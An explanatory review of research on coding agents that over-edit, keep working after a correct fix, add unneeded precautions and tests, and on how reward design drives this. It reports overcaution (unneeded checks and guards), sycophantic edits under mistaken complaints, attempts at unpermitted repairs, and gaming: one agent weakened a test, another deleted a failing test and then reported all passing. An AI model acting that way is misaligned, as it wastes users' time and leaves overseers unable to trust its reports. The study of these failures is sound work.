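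A more ordinary pressure on agents comes from users who complain about correct work. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, had simulated users tell Gemini models that their code was wrong without naming a failing case. When the complaint was mistaken, the models made needless edits 56 to 80% of the time. Having the model write down what it had checked, and how sure it was, before it read the complaint cut this to between 23 and 50%. Simply ordering the model to stand firm was not an adequate substitute, because on unfinished work such rules led Gemini 3.5 Flash to leave the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports.

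### Working on after the fix

The remaining case is the commonest one, in which the bug is real and the agent fixes it but doesn't stop there. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the state of the repository after every step an agent took, a step being one call to the model and the action that followed. When the run was over they ran the benchmark's hidden tests on every distinct patch. If *F* is the first step at which the patch passes and *S* is the last step of the run, then

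termination lag = *S* − *F*

normalized lag = (*S* − *F*) ÷ *S*

A 40-step run whose patch first passes at step 26 has a lag of 14 steps, or a normalized lag of 35% of the run. The table shows the median normalized lag for runs that ended with a correct patch and what the agents did in the extra steps. It also shows how many of the runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one.

| Model and benchmark | Share of the run after the first correct patch | Extra steps spent checking | Extra steps spent exploring | Extra steps spent editing source code | Runs that lost a correct fix |
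|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 35% | 63% | 21% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 37% | 62% | 15% | 5% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 60% | 59% | 29% | 4% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 54% | 48% | 29% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 55% | 22% | 5% | 4% |

Checking here means running existing tests, writing and running new test scripts, and building the project. Exploring means reading files, searching the code, and looking over the changes. The remaining steps were mostly deleting temporary files, writing the closing message, and reasoning without acting.

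Even when a large share of a run comes after the first correct patch, it can amount to only a few steps. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent small model, that share was 54% of the median run, or ten steps. GPT-6 Luna took six steps after its first correct patch. Laguna-XS.2, an open model, took a median of 57 on the same benchmark, and the text it had to reread at each step grew by 78% over that stretch, so the later steps also required more processing.

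Most of the extra work did not change the patch. In 61 to 96% of runs that reached a correct fix, the fix stayed correct to the end. In another 3 to 31%, the agent broke the fix and then repaired it. In the remaining 1 to 8%, it broke the fix and submitted the broken version.

Stopping late therefore wastes time and money more than it enlarges the diff. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) supports this. It reports that about 11% of the code in an agent's patch is unneeded on average, and that agents write this code while building and revising the fix. Stopping an agent promptly will not remove an unnecessary helper function that was part of its first attempt.

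### What the agent could not have known

Step *F*, when the patch becomes correct, can be identified only in hindsight because the agent doesn't have the hidden tests. An agent that always submitted its first edit would often be wrong. Even among runs that eventually reached a correct patch, the first edit to the source code was correct in only 38 to 82%. Some checking is therefore reasonable, and termination lag is an upper limit on the waste. Cim and colleagues present it as the most that a perfect stopping rule could save. Once a patch passes the hidden tests, further work cannot raise its score on them, but it may still find a fault that they don't cover.

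An agent could stop once the tests it can run have passed, but it would sometimes submit a faulty patch. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined about 6,000 recorded runs of eight open models. In about 30% of the runs where the agent saw the project's tests pass, its patch failed tests hidden from it. For Qwen3.6-27B in a simple harness, submitting at the first pass cut the cost of new runs by roughly a quarter but lowered the share of tasks solved by up to 3.9 percentage points. In a repeat on 386 fresh runs, waiting until the tests had passed twice on the same unchanged patch cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share solved by 1.0 point, though the true loss could be more than two points.

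They break the effect of a stopping rule into three factors:

change in solved tasks = −(share of runs the rule stops) × (share of those whose patch would have changed later) × (net repairs per later change)

With the twice-passed rule, the last factor, the value of the later changes, was about the same in both harnesses: 0.07 in the simple one and 0.08 in the more elaborate SWE-agent. But the model went on to alter its patch in 10% of the runs that the rule would stop in the simple harness and 40% in SWE-agent, so stopping lowered the score by 0.3 points in the simple harness and 2.8 in SWE-agent. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the factor was negative because later changes broke more than they repaired, and stopping early gave slightly better results. Because the right amount of further work depends on the model and the harness, no fixed number of checks suits them all.

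Agents do not seem to judge well when to stop. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether it wanted to submit, it agreed in only 6 to 7% of 439 cases. In well over half of the cases where it continued, the patch was already correct. Telling it in advance to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4% of the cost. Training it on its own runs, cut off at the second passing test, saved 30% with a loss of about 1.2 points, though the exact loss is again uncertain.

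### Signs of late stopping in a session

A user has no hidden tests to check against but can watch the diff. The clearest sign that an agent should have stopped sooner is that it keeps running commands after the diff has stopped changing. In the runs that Yang and colleagues studied, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after its first passing test in the simple harness, and in 80 to 87% of those runs it submitted the patch it already had. Some checking after a fix is reasonable, such as running the wider test suite once or reading the code that calls the changed function, but running the same tests a third time on unchanged code rarely is.

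Repetition is also easy to spot. *Wink* (2026), which draws on sessions that users of a coding tool had marked with a dislike, lists making the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row, repeatedly editing one file, and reasoning at length without making progress. An agent that does these things may be stuck rather than finished, so the user should check whether the tests pass before deciding which. A function that appears in one turn of a long cleanup and vanishes a few turns later is a similar warning.

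An agent's messages sometimes show that it should have stopped sooner. If it writes that the code needs no further work and then keeps editing, the later edits need their own justification, and the user can ask for it or undo them. When the task is a bug report, a warning sign is an edit made before any attempt to reproduce the bug. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the issue before making any edit in 49.2% of the runs where it correctly left the code unchanged, compared with 30.0% of the runs where it changed something.

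Committing the code when the relevant tests first pass guards against the 1 to 8% of runs in which the agent finds a good fix and then loses it. If the agent keeps working, the user can compare the final version with that commit to see what the extra work changed, and revert if it made things worse.

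## Judging extra tests, checks and defensive code

Much of the extra work agents do on a small request is precautionary. Cim and colleagues found that checking is what agents do most often after a correct fix. Agents also leave new tests and defensive code in the project. These precautions are harder to judge than a renamed variable because their value depends on a failure that may never happen.

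An agent might copy a data file before deleting it. The backup is sensible if no other copy exists, but unnecessary if version control already keeps every earlier version of the file or a script can regenerate it in seconds. The agent's action looks the same either way, so a reviewer can't judge it without knowing something about the project.

### Four ways to treat a risk

Risk managers classify responses to a risk as avoiding, transferring, mitigating or accepting it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this scheme to coding agents in *ParanoiaEval*. For each possible failure, they ask whether a fact about the project or the request already determines the response. The following examples come from their benchmark.

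Defensive code is unnecessary when a project has already removed the source of the risk. Suppose a user asks an agent to replace an old way of counting bits with Python's `int.bit_count()`. The agent might add a fallback for Python versions that lack this method, but the project supports only Python 3.10 and later, where the method always exists, so the fallback would never run. The fallback would be reasonable if a note in the file said that another tool, still on Python 3.8, copies this code.

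Transferring a risk means leaving it to somebody or something else. A user asks for a one-line change to how a program handles failed imports. The change could break something elsewhere, but the project's continuous integration service automatically tests every pull request on three operating systems and six versions of Python. The agent should add one test for the fix and run the nearby tests. Running the whole suite would repeat the service's work, but would be worth doing in a project without such a service.

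Mitigating a risk means reducing it to an acceptable level, and a user may say how much checking that takes. If a user asks whether the tests pass and says that running one named test file is enough, an agent that runs the whole suite, or runs that file three times, has exceeded the user's limit.

If a user asks an agent to change a version number from `0.16.1.pre1` to `0.16.1` and says that this is the final release number, the agent would waste time by asking for confirmation or describing the number as provisional. The user could be wrong, but has decided to accept that risk.

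A precaution is therefore justified when the failure can happen, nobody else is handling it, the person in charge has not chosen to accept it, and the precaution stays within any limit that person has set. Validating a number that customers type into a web form meets these conditions, but validating a number that the calling function has just checked does not.

A reviewer should not assume that an extra check does nothing, because unneeded code often changes how a program behaves. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* examined blocks of agents' code that could be undone without failing a test. Of these, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or hiding an error on inputs similar to the tested ones, and only 11% were inert guards or duplicate checks. Some of the changes in behaviour may be useful, since a third of the blocks in developers' own patches could also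 be undone without failing a test.

### Two hundred pairs of tasks

To find realistic cases, Luo and colleagues searched 18,922 sessions in which developers used coding agents. Two experts confirmed 5,574 stretches of work in which an agent took a precaution that the facts did not call for. The team sorted these into 44 recurring situations and used them to build 200 pairs of tasks in 50 open-source projects, with 50 pairs for each treatment. The tasks in a pair differ in one fact, such as the note about Python 3.8. The fact is never phrased as an instruction, so the agent has to work out what follows from it.

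Eight models attempted all 400 tasks three times, for a total of 9,600 runs. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had taken a precaution that the fact made unnecessary. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of 200 test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under test, but a check with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge found no significant sign of favouritism.

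The benchmark has two measures of its own:

violation rate = runs with an unnecessary precaution ÷ all runs in which the fact is present

evidence responsiveness = 1 − (rate of the precaution with the fact present ÷ rate with the fact absent)

| Model | Tasks completed | Violation rate | Same precaution with the fact absent | Evidence responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 11.2% | 30.0% | 62.8% |
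| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3% | 17.7% | 51.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 18.2% | 42.7% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6% | 21.0% | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4% | 22.2% | 45.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 25.5% | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 58.7% | 78.7% | 25.4% |

A low violation rate can mislead because an agent that never tested or guarded anything would score zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate partly because it took the precaution in only 30% of runs even when nothing ruled it out. Adding a fact that ruled it out lowered that figure by 18.8 points, the smallest drop of the eight models. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a higher violation rate, but the fact changed its behavior more, with a drop of 33.7 points. Evidence responsiveness can also mislead because it is a ratio that depends on the starting rate. Claude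 Opus 5 cut back by 20.0 points, slightly more than Sonnet 4.6, yet it has by far the lowest responsiveness because it started from such a high rate. It is safest to compare how often each model took the precaution with and without the fact.

Models that completed more tasks did not take fewer unnecessary precautions. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between task success and violation rate was 0.55, which would mean that more capable models do worse, but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, since 92.7% of the runs with an unnecessary precaution completed the task.

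Luo and colleagues also asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 completed runs, half of which included an unnecessary precaution. Satisfaction averaged 3.85 out of 5 for runs without one and 2.58 for runs with one. Developers would have accepted 78% of the former as they stood, compared with 38% of the latter. Even minor excess, such as a line or two of code or one quick extra test run, lowered acceptance to 52%. However, each record was shown with the fact that determined whether a precaution was necessary, and the rating scale mentioned wasted time and maintenance, so the ratings show how developers react to excess once they can recognise it. A reviewer who did not know that continuous integration runs the full test suite might not notice that the agent had run it unnecessarily.

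### Limits on checking, and demands for certainty

The eight models responded very differently to the four kinds of fact:

| What the fact established | Precaution taken with the fact absent | With the fact present | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on the checking (mitigate) | 78.5% | 26.4% | 52.1 |
| The user's decision to live with the risk (accept) | 54.0% | 19.3% | 34.7 |
| That the failure cannot happen (avoid) | 39.2% | 30.2% | 9.0 |
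| That somebody else deals with it (transfer) | 21.8% | 20.9% | 0.9 |

Luo and colleagues explain the size of the first drop by the fact that an agent can always run another test. Without a limit, it has to decide for itself when to stop, and it usually stops late. In one pair, GPT-5.6 Terra had to report whether the tests passed. With the limit stated, it ran the one named file and reported 69 passing tests after 10 seconds. Without the limit, it chose the project's broadest test command, ran into optional components that the machine could not load, and reported 86 errors after 45 seconds. The wider run was not a violation, because nothing ruled it out, but it gave the user a less useful answer.

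The drop also has less interesting explanations. Without a limit, nearly four in five runs exceeded the limit set later, so there was more room for improvement than with the other treatments. The limits were in the request, where the agent could not miss them, while the facts about avoidance and transfer were mostly in the project's files. A sentence saying that one command "is all that is needed" is also close to an instruction. Nobody has yet compared the same fact in both places to see how much its location matters. Until somebody does, a user whose project has continuous integration has good reason to mention it in the request.

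Demanding certainty from a coding agent can add redundant checks without improving its success. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, gave agents 24 small coding tasks in several wordings. One version told the agent to "re-verify the change repeatedly" and not to finish until it was certain that nothing could be wrong. In all six open models whose reasoning they could read, this wording typically added one more check of something already settled. It also added about 1.75 tool calls after the visible tests had passed, a result they treat as suggestive. The models wrote 1.3 to 1.9 times as much reasoning, and success did not improve.

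The agents already solved nearly all of these tasks, so extra checking had little chance to help. The wording also combined a demand for certainty with an explicit order to recheck, and the study cannot separate their effects. Still, Weinberger and Hozez's alternative is easy to adopt. The agent runs the relevant tests after its last edit and reruns them only after a failure or a relevant change. They also found that, on a task with an ambiguous description, a prompt pressing agents to stop early led them to skip a requirements file in the project. Three of five runs with that prompt failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five under the plain request.

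### Whether an agent's tests improve its fix

Agents often write tests while they work, but in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found little sign that these tests helped leading models from late 2025 produce better fixes. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

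Those models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved 359 issues, the same number as before, and produced 20% more output. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write any, it solved 304 issues instead of 317 and read 49% less input. With the same instruction, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 291 instead of 300. None of these differences in issues solved is statistically significant, but the uncertainty range for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so the tests may have helped a little. The agents could also still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment tested only the effect of writing new test files, not of testing in general.

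The effect is small partly because many of these files barely test anything. A test needs an assertion, a line that makes it fail if a condition is false. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 5 assertions per solved issue and 20 lines that only printed a value for the agent to read. A file that mostly prints values is an experiment, and there is no reason to keep it once the agent has seen the result.

Tests with assertions can also be wrong in the same way as the code. Suppose a manager asks for last week's sales, meaning Monday to Sunday, and the agent takes this to mean the past seven days. It will write both the function and the test that way, and the test will pass. Using a separate tool to write the tests does not fully solve the problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports a study of two older models that used such a tool. Of the first patches that passed the tool's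 tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the tests the researchers had withheld.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured how well an agent's tests separate correct repairs from incorrect ones. They had a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, write tests for issues and ran these tests on a fixed set of correct and incorrect repairs. The tests passed 68% of the correct repairs and 30% of the incorrect ones, and at least half of the tests contained no assertion. Only 23.5% of the repairs that passed were correct, but this figure depends heavily on the set, in which, judging by the other rates, only about one repair in nine was correct. If half the set had been correct, about 69% of the repairs that passed would have been correct.

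A long test file is not necessarily thorough. After training that rewarded tests for catching faulty versions of a patch, one model's tests had a median of 33 lines instead of 42, but 11 assertions instead of none. These tests accepted 12.6% of the incorrect repairs.

Other studies also find that passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct. Yang and colleagues found that 72% of Qwen3.6-27B's patches were correct when the tests it was running when they first passed were in the file or module that held the hidden tests, compared with 60% when it had run only its own script. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, reports a smaller gap. On stages where some agents' own tests passed and others' failed, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time for the agents whose tests had passed and 47.9% for the others.

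Mocks also weaken tests. A mock replaces a real component with a fake that gives prearranged answers. A mock of a payment service lets a test run quickly without charging anyone's card. But if the real service changes the format of its replies, the mock will keep using the old one, and the test will keep passing even though customers cannot pay.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 1.2 million commits from 2025 in projects set up for coding agents. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest, which may include work by agents that left no signature. They identified mocks by the names in the code and did not judge whether each one was needed. The gap is therefore a reason to look at what an agent has mocked, but it does not show that the extra mocks were mistakes.

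### The case for more tests

The best argument for letting agents write many tests is that a test that didn't help with the current fix may still catch a later mistake, and good evidence supports this. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who fixed the same issue in SWE-bench Verified, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Most of the apparent bloat was therefore tests, and the researchers checked whether those tests were any good.

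One study used mutation testing, which means planting small bugs in working code and counting how many the tests catch. Of 1,962 bugs planted across 271 issues, the agents' tests caught 68.1%, the tests already in the same files caught 45.6%, and the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the hidden tests missed.

This is compatible with the finding that agents' tests accept many wrong patches, because the mutation study included only patches that had already passed the hidden tests. An agent's test largely records what the agent thinks the code should do. If the agent is right, the test will fail when someone later breaks that behaviour, but if it has misunderstood the request, the test will accept the wrong behaviour and fail when someone corrects it.

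Tests can also save a reviewer time. An assertion that `total_sales([10, 20, 30])` equals 60 takes a few seconds to read and shows what the function should do, while the function's code may take much longer to follow. Reading tests becomes more attractive as agents produce more code than people can read closely. But none of these studies timed reviewers with and without the tests, and the tests save time only if somebody reads the assertions. Tests also take time to run, and somebody has to update them whenever the intended behaviour changes.

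### Deciding which tests to keep

A reviewer can sort an agent's tests in five steps, and the agent can do most of the mechanical work.

1. Look at changes to existing tests before reading the new ones. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a check that a value was 5 with a check that passed for almost any value. In another case, the agent deleted a test it could not get to pass and then reported that everything passed. Restore the old test unless the request was to change the behaviour it checks.
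2. Delete new tests that cannot fail, such as those that only print values or only check a mock's prearranged answer. If a mock replaces something that would be quick and safe to use for real, have the agent use the real thing.
3. Undo the agent's change to the code, keep its tests, and run them. For a bug fix, at least one should fail now and pass when the change is back. When Mohsin and colleagues removed this comparison from their system for choosing patches, the share of issues it solved fell from 52.8% to 47.4%.
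4. If a test passes both ways, break the code on purpose. *Integrating AI Coding Agents into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests changes such as turning `<` into `>`, which an agent can make quickly. Keep the test if it catches a plausible mistake that no other test catches. Some deliberate changes turn out to make no difference to the result, so try more than one before deleting a test.
5. Compare the expected result in each remaining test with the request, not with the code.

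Take the shop's `total_sales` function, which left out the last day until the agent fixed it. The agent also made the function skip missing figures, and suppose it added these five tests:

| Test | With the agent's change undone | With the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[10, 20, 30]` gives 60 | Fails, gives 30 | Passes | Keep |
| `[5, 5]` gives 10 | Fails, gives 5 | Passes | Delete, because it catches the same mistake |
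| An empty list gives 0 | Passes | Passes | Keep if the shop can have a period with no entries |
| A mock of `total_sales` gives 60 | Passes | Passes | Delete, because it never runs the function |
| `[10, None, 30]` gives 40 | Fails with an error | Passes | Ask what the shop wants |

The empty list is worth testing because somebody might later rewrite the function to start the total from the first day's figure. That version would still add up `[10, 20, 30]` correctly but would crash on an empty list.

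The test with the missing figure (`None`) most needs human review. It fails without the agent's change and passes with it, as a good test of a bug fix should, but nobody asked the function to skip missing figures. If the shop would rather see an error than a total that is too low, the reviewer should delete both the test and the guard it tests.

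## Why agents build more than they are asked for

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* found that little unneeded code is left over from earlier work, such as a debugging line the agent forgot to remove or a failed first attempt. The researchers replayed 6,728 successful runs by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified and traced each unneeded block of code to the step that wrote it. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of these blocks, steps that revised it produced 11%, and steps that explored the project or reproduced the bug produced only 4%. So the cause has to be something that affects how models write the fix itself.

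Developers write unneeded code too. By the benchmark's tests, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were necessary, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. A stricter check put agents 4.5 points behind, but it favours developers because it used their patches as part of its standard. Some excess therefore needs no explanation specific to AI, but we still need one for why some models rewrite far more than others on the same task and why nearly all of them edit code that already works.

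The companies behind the leading commercial models publish little about the tasks and rewards they train on, so most explanations of those models are inferences from outside. Researchers can run training experiments on small open models, and they can vary the wording of a request for any model. Judged by that evidence, the candidate causes stand as follows:

| Candidate cause | Experimental evidence | Strength |
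|---|---|---|
| Rewards that check tests and ignore the size of the edit | Several training experiments on small open models | Good for those models, inferred for commercial ones |
| Training tasks that always require a change | One training experiment, which also penalised edits | Suggestive |
| Compliance with what the user seems to want | Controlled changes of wording, including on commercial models | Good |
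| Requests that leave the scope open | Changes of wording, and comparisons between kinds of task | Moderate |
| Standing instructions that urge thoroughness | Repeated runs of a single task | Moderate |
| Human preference for longer answers | None that isolates it for code changes | Weak |

### How a test-only reward scores two patches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, describe passing unit tests as the usual score for code in published training recipes. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

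advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the `total_sales` function, some using the one-line fix and others the 25-line version. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If six pass and two fail, each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.58 and each failing one −1.73. The one-line fix and the 25-line version get the same 0.58 if they pass the same tests, so this reward can't favour the smaller patch.

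The usual explanation for why edits grow is that the model can't see the tests its patch must pass. A guard for empty input might satisfy a test that the short fix would fail. If guarded patches pass even slightly more often, training over thousands of tasks will reinforce adding guards, and it doesn't penalise their extra length.

This second step is less certain, because extra code can also make tests fail. A guard that hides an error will fail a test that expects the error, and every added line is another chance to make a mistake. In Zhan and colleagues' data, smaller repairs were slightly more likely to pass, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 in the two models. It follows from the arithmetic that the reward doesn't depend on the size of the code, but the idea that guards protect against unknown tests is only plausible, and the evidence from small debugging tasks leans slightly against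 it.

### What test-only training did to edits

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, planted bugs in correct programs and trained small open models to repair them. When the reward depended only on passing tests, edits grew as the pass rate rose. The team then tried a reward that also accounted for edit size. These are the results for the larger of their two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on Python and Verilog, a hardware description language. A "small" repair passes the tests and changes no more lines than the known repair.

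| Training | Python: passes | Python: passes and small | Verilog: passes | Verilog: passes and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Test-only reward | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Edit-aware reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

After test-only training, the model repaired more of the Verilog programs than before but made a small repair in fewer than one in ten attempts. The Verilog training and test programs came from the same collection, so the last row may overstate how well the edit-aware reward works.

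Zhan and colleagues' results give mixed support to their claim that test-only rewards are the root cause of over-editing. After test-only training, Qwen3.5-4B's average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines on the training tasks. On 1,205 tasks kept out of training, its average edit shrank from 15.3 to 13.8 lines, and a 9-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Precision did fall at all three model sizes tested. On real issues from SWE-bench Verified, however, test-only training brought a 27-billion-parameter model's successful patches closer to the length of the human ones, from 62% longer to 47% longer.

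These results better support the narrower claim that rewarding a model only for passing tests doesn't restrain unneeded edits, and in some settings makes them worse. The experiments also began with models that their makers had already trained. Before Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, it already edited 69% of the bug-free programs it was asked to fix, and their experiment can't show where that tendency came from.

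### Putting the size of the edit into the reward

PRepair, the method that Ke and colleagues propose, starts by measuring how much of the program a repair changed:

edit cost = lines inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ lines in the buggy program

A repair that fails the tests earns 0. One that passes earns

reward = 1 − *β* × *S*(*z*), with *S*(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which its edit cost exceeds the average for the passing attempts in its group. The function *S* turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1, so a larger edit always loses more, but never more than *β*. The penalty applies only when the share of attempts that pass reaches a threshold, *α*. Below it, every passing repair earns the full 1, so that the model learns to repair the program before it learns to do so briefly. The results above used *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.05.

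If all eight attempts at `total_sales` pass, four with the one-line fix and four with the 25-line version, their edit costs are 0.2 and 5, because the buggy function has five lines. The short repairs are then one standard deviation below the average cost and the long ones one above, which makes their rewards 0.987 and 0.963. GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so this small difference becomes advantages of +1 and −1. The group now gives the model a clear signal to prefer the one-line fix, whereas it gave no signal under the test-only reward.

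The calculation compares the model's passing attempts with each other, so it needs no reference repair. A laboratory could use it on tasks for which nobody knows the minimal patch. But it cannot distinguish needed lines from unneeded ones, so if every passing attempt is bloated, it only favours the least bloated one.

The penalty seems to matter more than the threshold. When the team applied the penalty to every group, whatever its pass rate, 81.7% of the Python attempts were small passing repairs, nearly the same as with the threshold.

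Ke and colleagues report that making edits smaller mostly did not reduce correctness. Zhan and colleagues tried the same reward on newer models and found that, compared with test-only training, the pass rate was 1.8 points lower at 4 billion parameters and 4.6 lower at 9 billion, but 1.0 higher at 27 billion. Their own reward gives two thirds of the weight to the tests and one third to a score that combines precision with the share of planted bugs repaired. It reduced the average edit to about three lines at every size, and the pass rate was either higher than with test-only training or at most 1.4 points lower.

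With that reward, the 27-billion-parameter model reached a precision of 79.2%, compared with 61.5% for the much more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol repaired more programs. The team trained and tested its model on a benchmark that several team members had helped build, which probably gave the model an advantage. But Zhu and colleagues also found that edits were much smaller when the reward included edit size than when it was based on correctness alone, with an excess of 0.050 compared with 0.189. The best-supported causal claim in this area is that a reward can make small models edit less.

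### Training tasks that always contain a bug

Gloaguen and colleagues found agents patching bugs that had already been fixed, and suggest that this habit comes from training dominated by tasks that require a change. A model that never sees a correct program in training has no chance to learn that leaving it unchanged can be right. Chen and colleagues saw agents keep attempting repairs they had no permission to make, and similarly blame "training for completion". Neither team trained a model to test its explanation, so both explanations are inferences.

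Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs to their 5,274 buggy training programs, with the same request to fix the code. Afterwards, Qwen3.5-4B left 73.7% of correct programs unchanged, compared with 19.3% after test-only training on buggy programs. Its repairs of buggy programs also shrank from 13.8 lines to 3.8, although nothing penalised their length. The pass rate fell from 55.1% to 50.6%.

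However, the experiment both included correct programs in training and lowered the reward for every line the model changed in them, so the improvement can't be credited to the correct programs alone. Another result suggests that the reward matters at least as much. A model trained only on buggy programs, with a precision-based reward, left 48.0% of correct programs unchanged, up from 30.6% before training, so training only on buggy programs doesn't by itself make a model edit more.

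### Doing what the user seems to want

A request to fix something implies that something is broken, and agents tend to act on that implication. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents edited already-fixed code more often when told to edit the code. In the refactoring experiments, agents mostly kept making changes when a user kept asking for them. Because these researchers either varied only the wording or held it constant and observed what the agents did, their results apply directly to commercial models, whatever their training data contains.

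Training and prompt wording have separate effects. When Zhan and colleagues told models to check whether a program had a bug and to return it unchanged if not, every model left more correct programs alone, with increases of 14 to 44 percentage points. But even with that instruction, Qwen3.5-4B left fewer correct programs alone after test-only training (51.4%) than before it (68.3%). The models' written reasoning may help explain why. The 9-billion-parameter model with test-only training argued from the prompt that a bug must exist 0.59 times per thousand words, compared with 0.04 times for the one trained for precision. Written reasoning is uncertain evidence about what caused an answer, but here it is consistent with the models' behaviour.

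An open scope gives the agent more room to guess. Zhu and colleagues found the largest excess in repairs to slice bounds, the numbers that set which part of a list to take. Models repaired 87% of these bugs, a higher rate than for any other type the researchers singled out, so difficulty doesn't explain the excess. They suggest that models may treat a wrong bound as a sign of wider problems, such as missing input checks. That explanation is an inference, but asking models to preserve the code worked, which supports the general point about scope.

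Larger tasks also leave more decisions open. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* found that working code made up 21% of the extra edits on the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, where most extra edits were tests and documentation. On DeepSWE, a set of larger tasks that mostly ask for new features, working code made up 58%. Models that solved more of the DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code. The unneeded share of developers' patches was also larger on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Verified, and about as large as the agents', so the nature of the work explains part of the difference. The tests may explain another part, because a test suite for a large feature is more likely to fail to cover code that somebody needs.

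### Instructions that ask for more, and raters who like it

An agent may build more than the user requested because it is also following a standing instruction. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, had agents build the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. In some runs, the project's CLAUDE.md file contained the hidden system prompt of Google's coding agent, Antigravity, which calls for a premium, modern interface. With that prompt, the median number of lines Claude Opus 4.7 added rose from about 2,200 to 3,011 at high reasoning effort, and from 2,150 to 3,878 at the next level up. A one-paragraph paraphrase of the prompt had much the same effect.

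With the design prompt, the application looked better but did not work any better. At the higher effort level, all six runs without the prompt worked on the first attempt, compared with four of six with the full prompt and one of six with the paraphrase. The agent was technically following instructions, but the specification had not asked for any of this polish. Mehta did not assign the conditions at random, and each had only six runs, so the direction of the effect on code size is more reliable than its magnitude.

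Human preferences could also contribute to overbuilding. Companies train models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people comparing chat assistants' answers often prefer the longer one. A coding agent trained this way may write more code than needed. No public experiment seems to have tested whether this training makes code changes larger, and the developers in two studies described earlier disliked overbuilding.

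Those developers, however, were reading the changes. In Mehta's study, a language model rated screenshots of the finished application, and a person checked each rating. The versions with more interface code averaged 4.5 or more out of 5, compared with 3.0 for the plain ones. If a company collects ratings from people who see only the product, it could well reward extra code that someone reviewing the diff would reject. Whether any company does this isn't public.

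### Rewriting another model's code

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make larger edits to code they didn't write. Five models wrote functions for real projects written in Rust. Each model then made the same requested change to every working version, including its own. For each task, the smallest of the five edits scores 0 and the largest scores 1.

| Model making the edit | Average score on its own code | Average score on the other four models' code |
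|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

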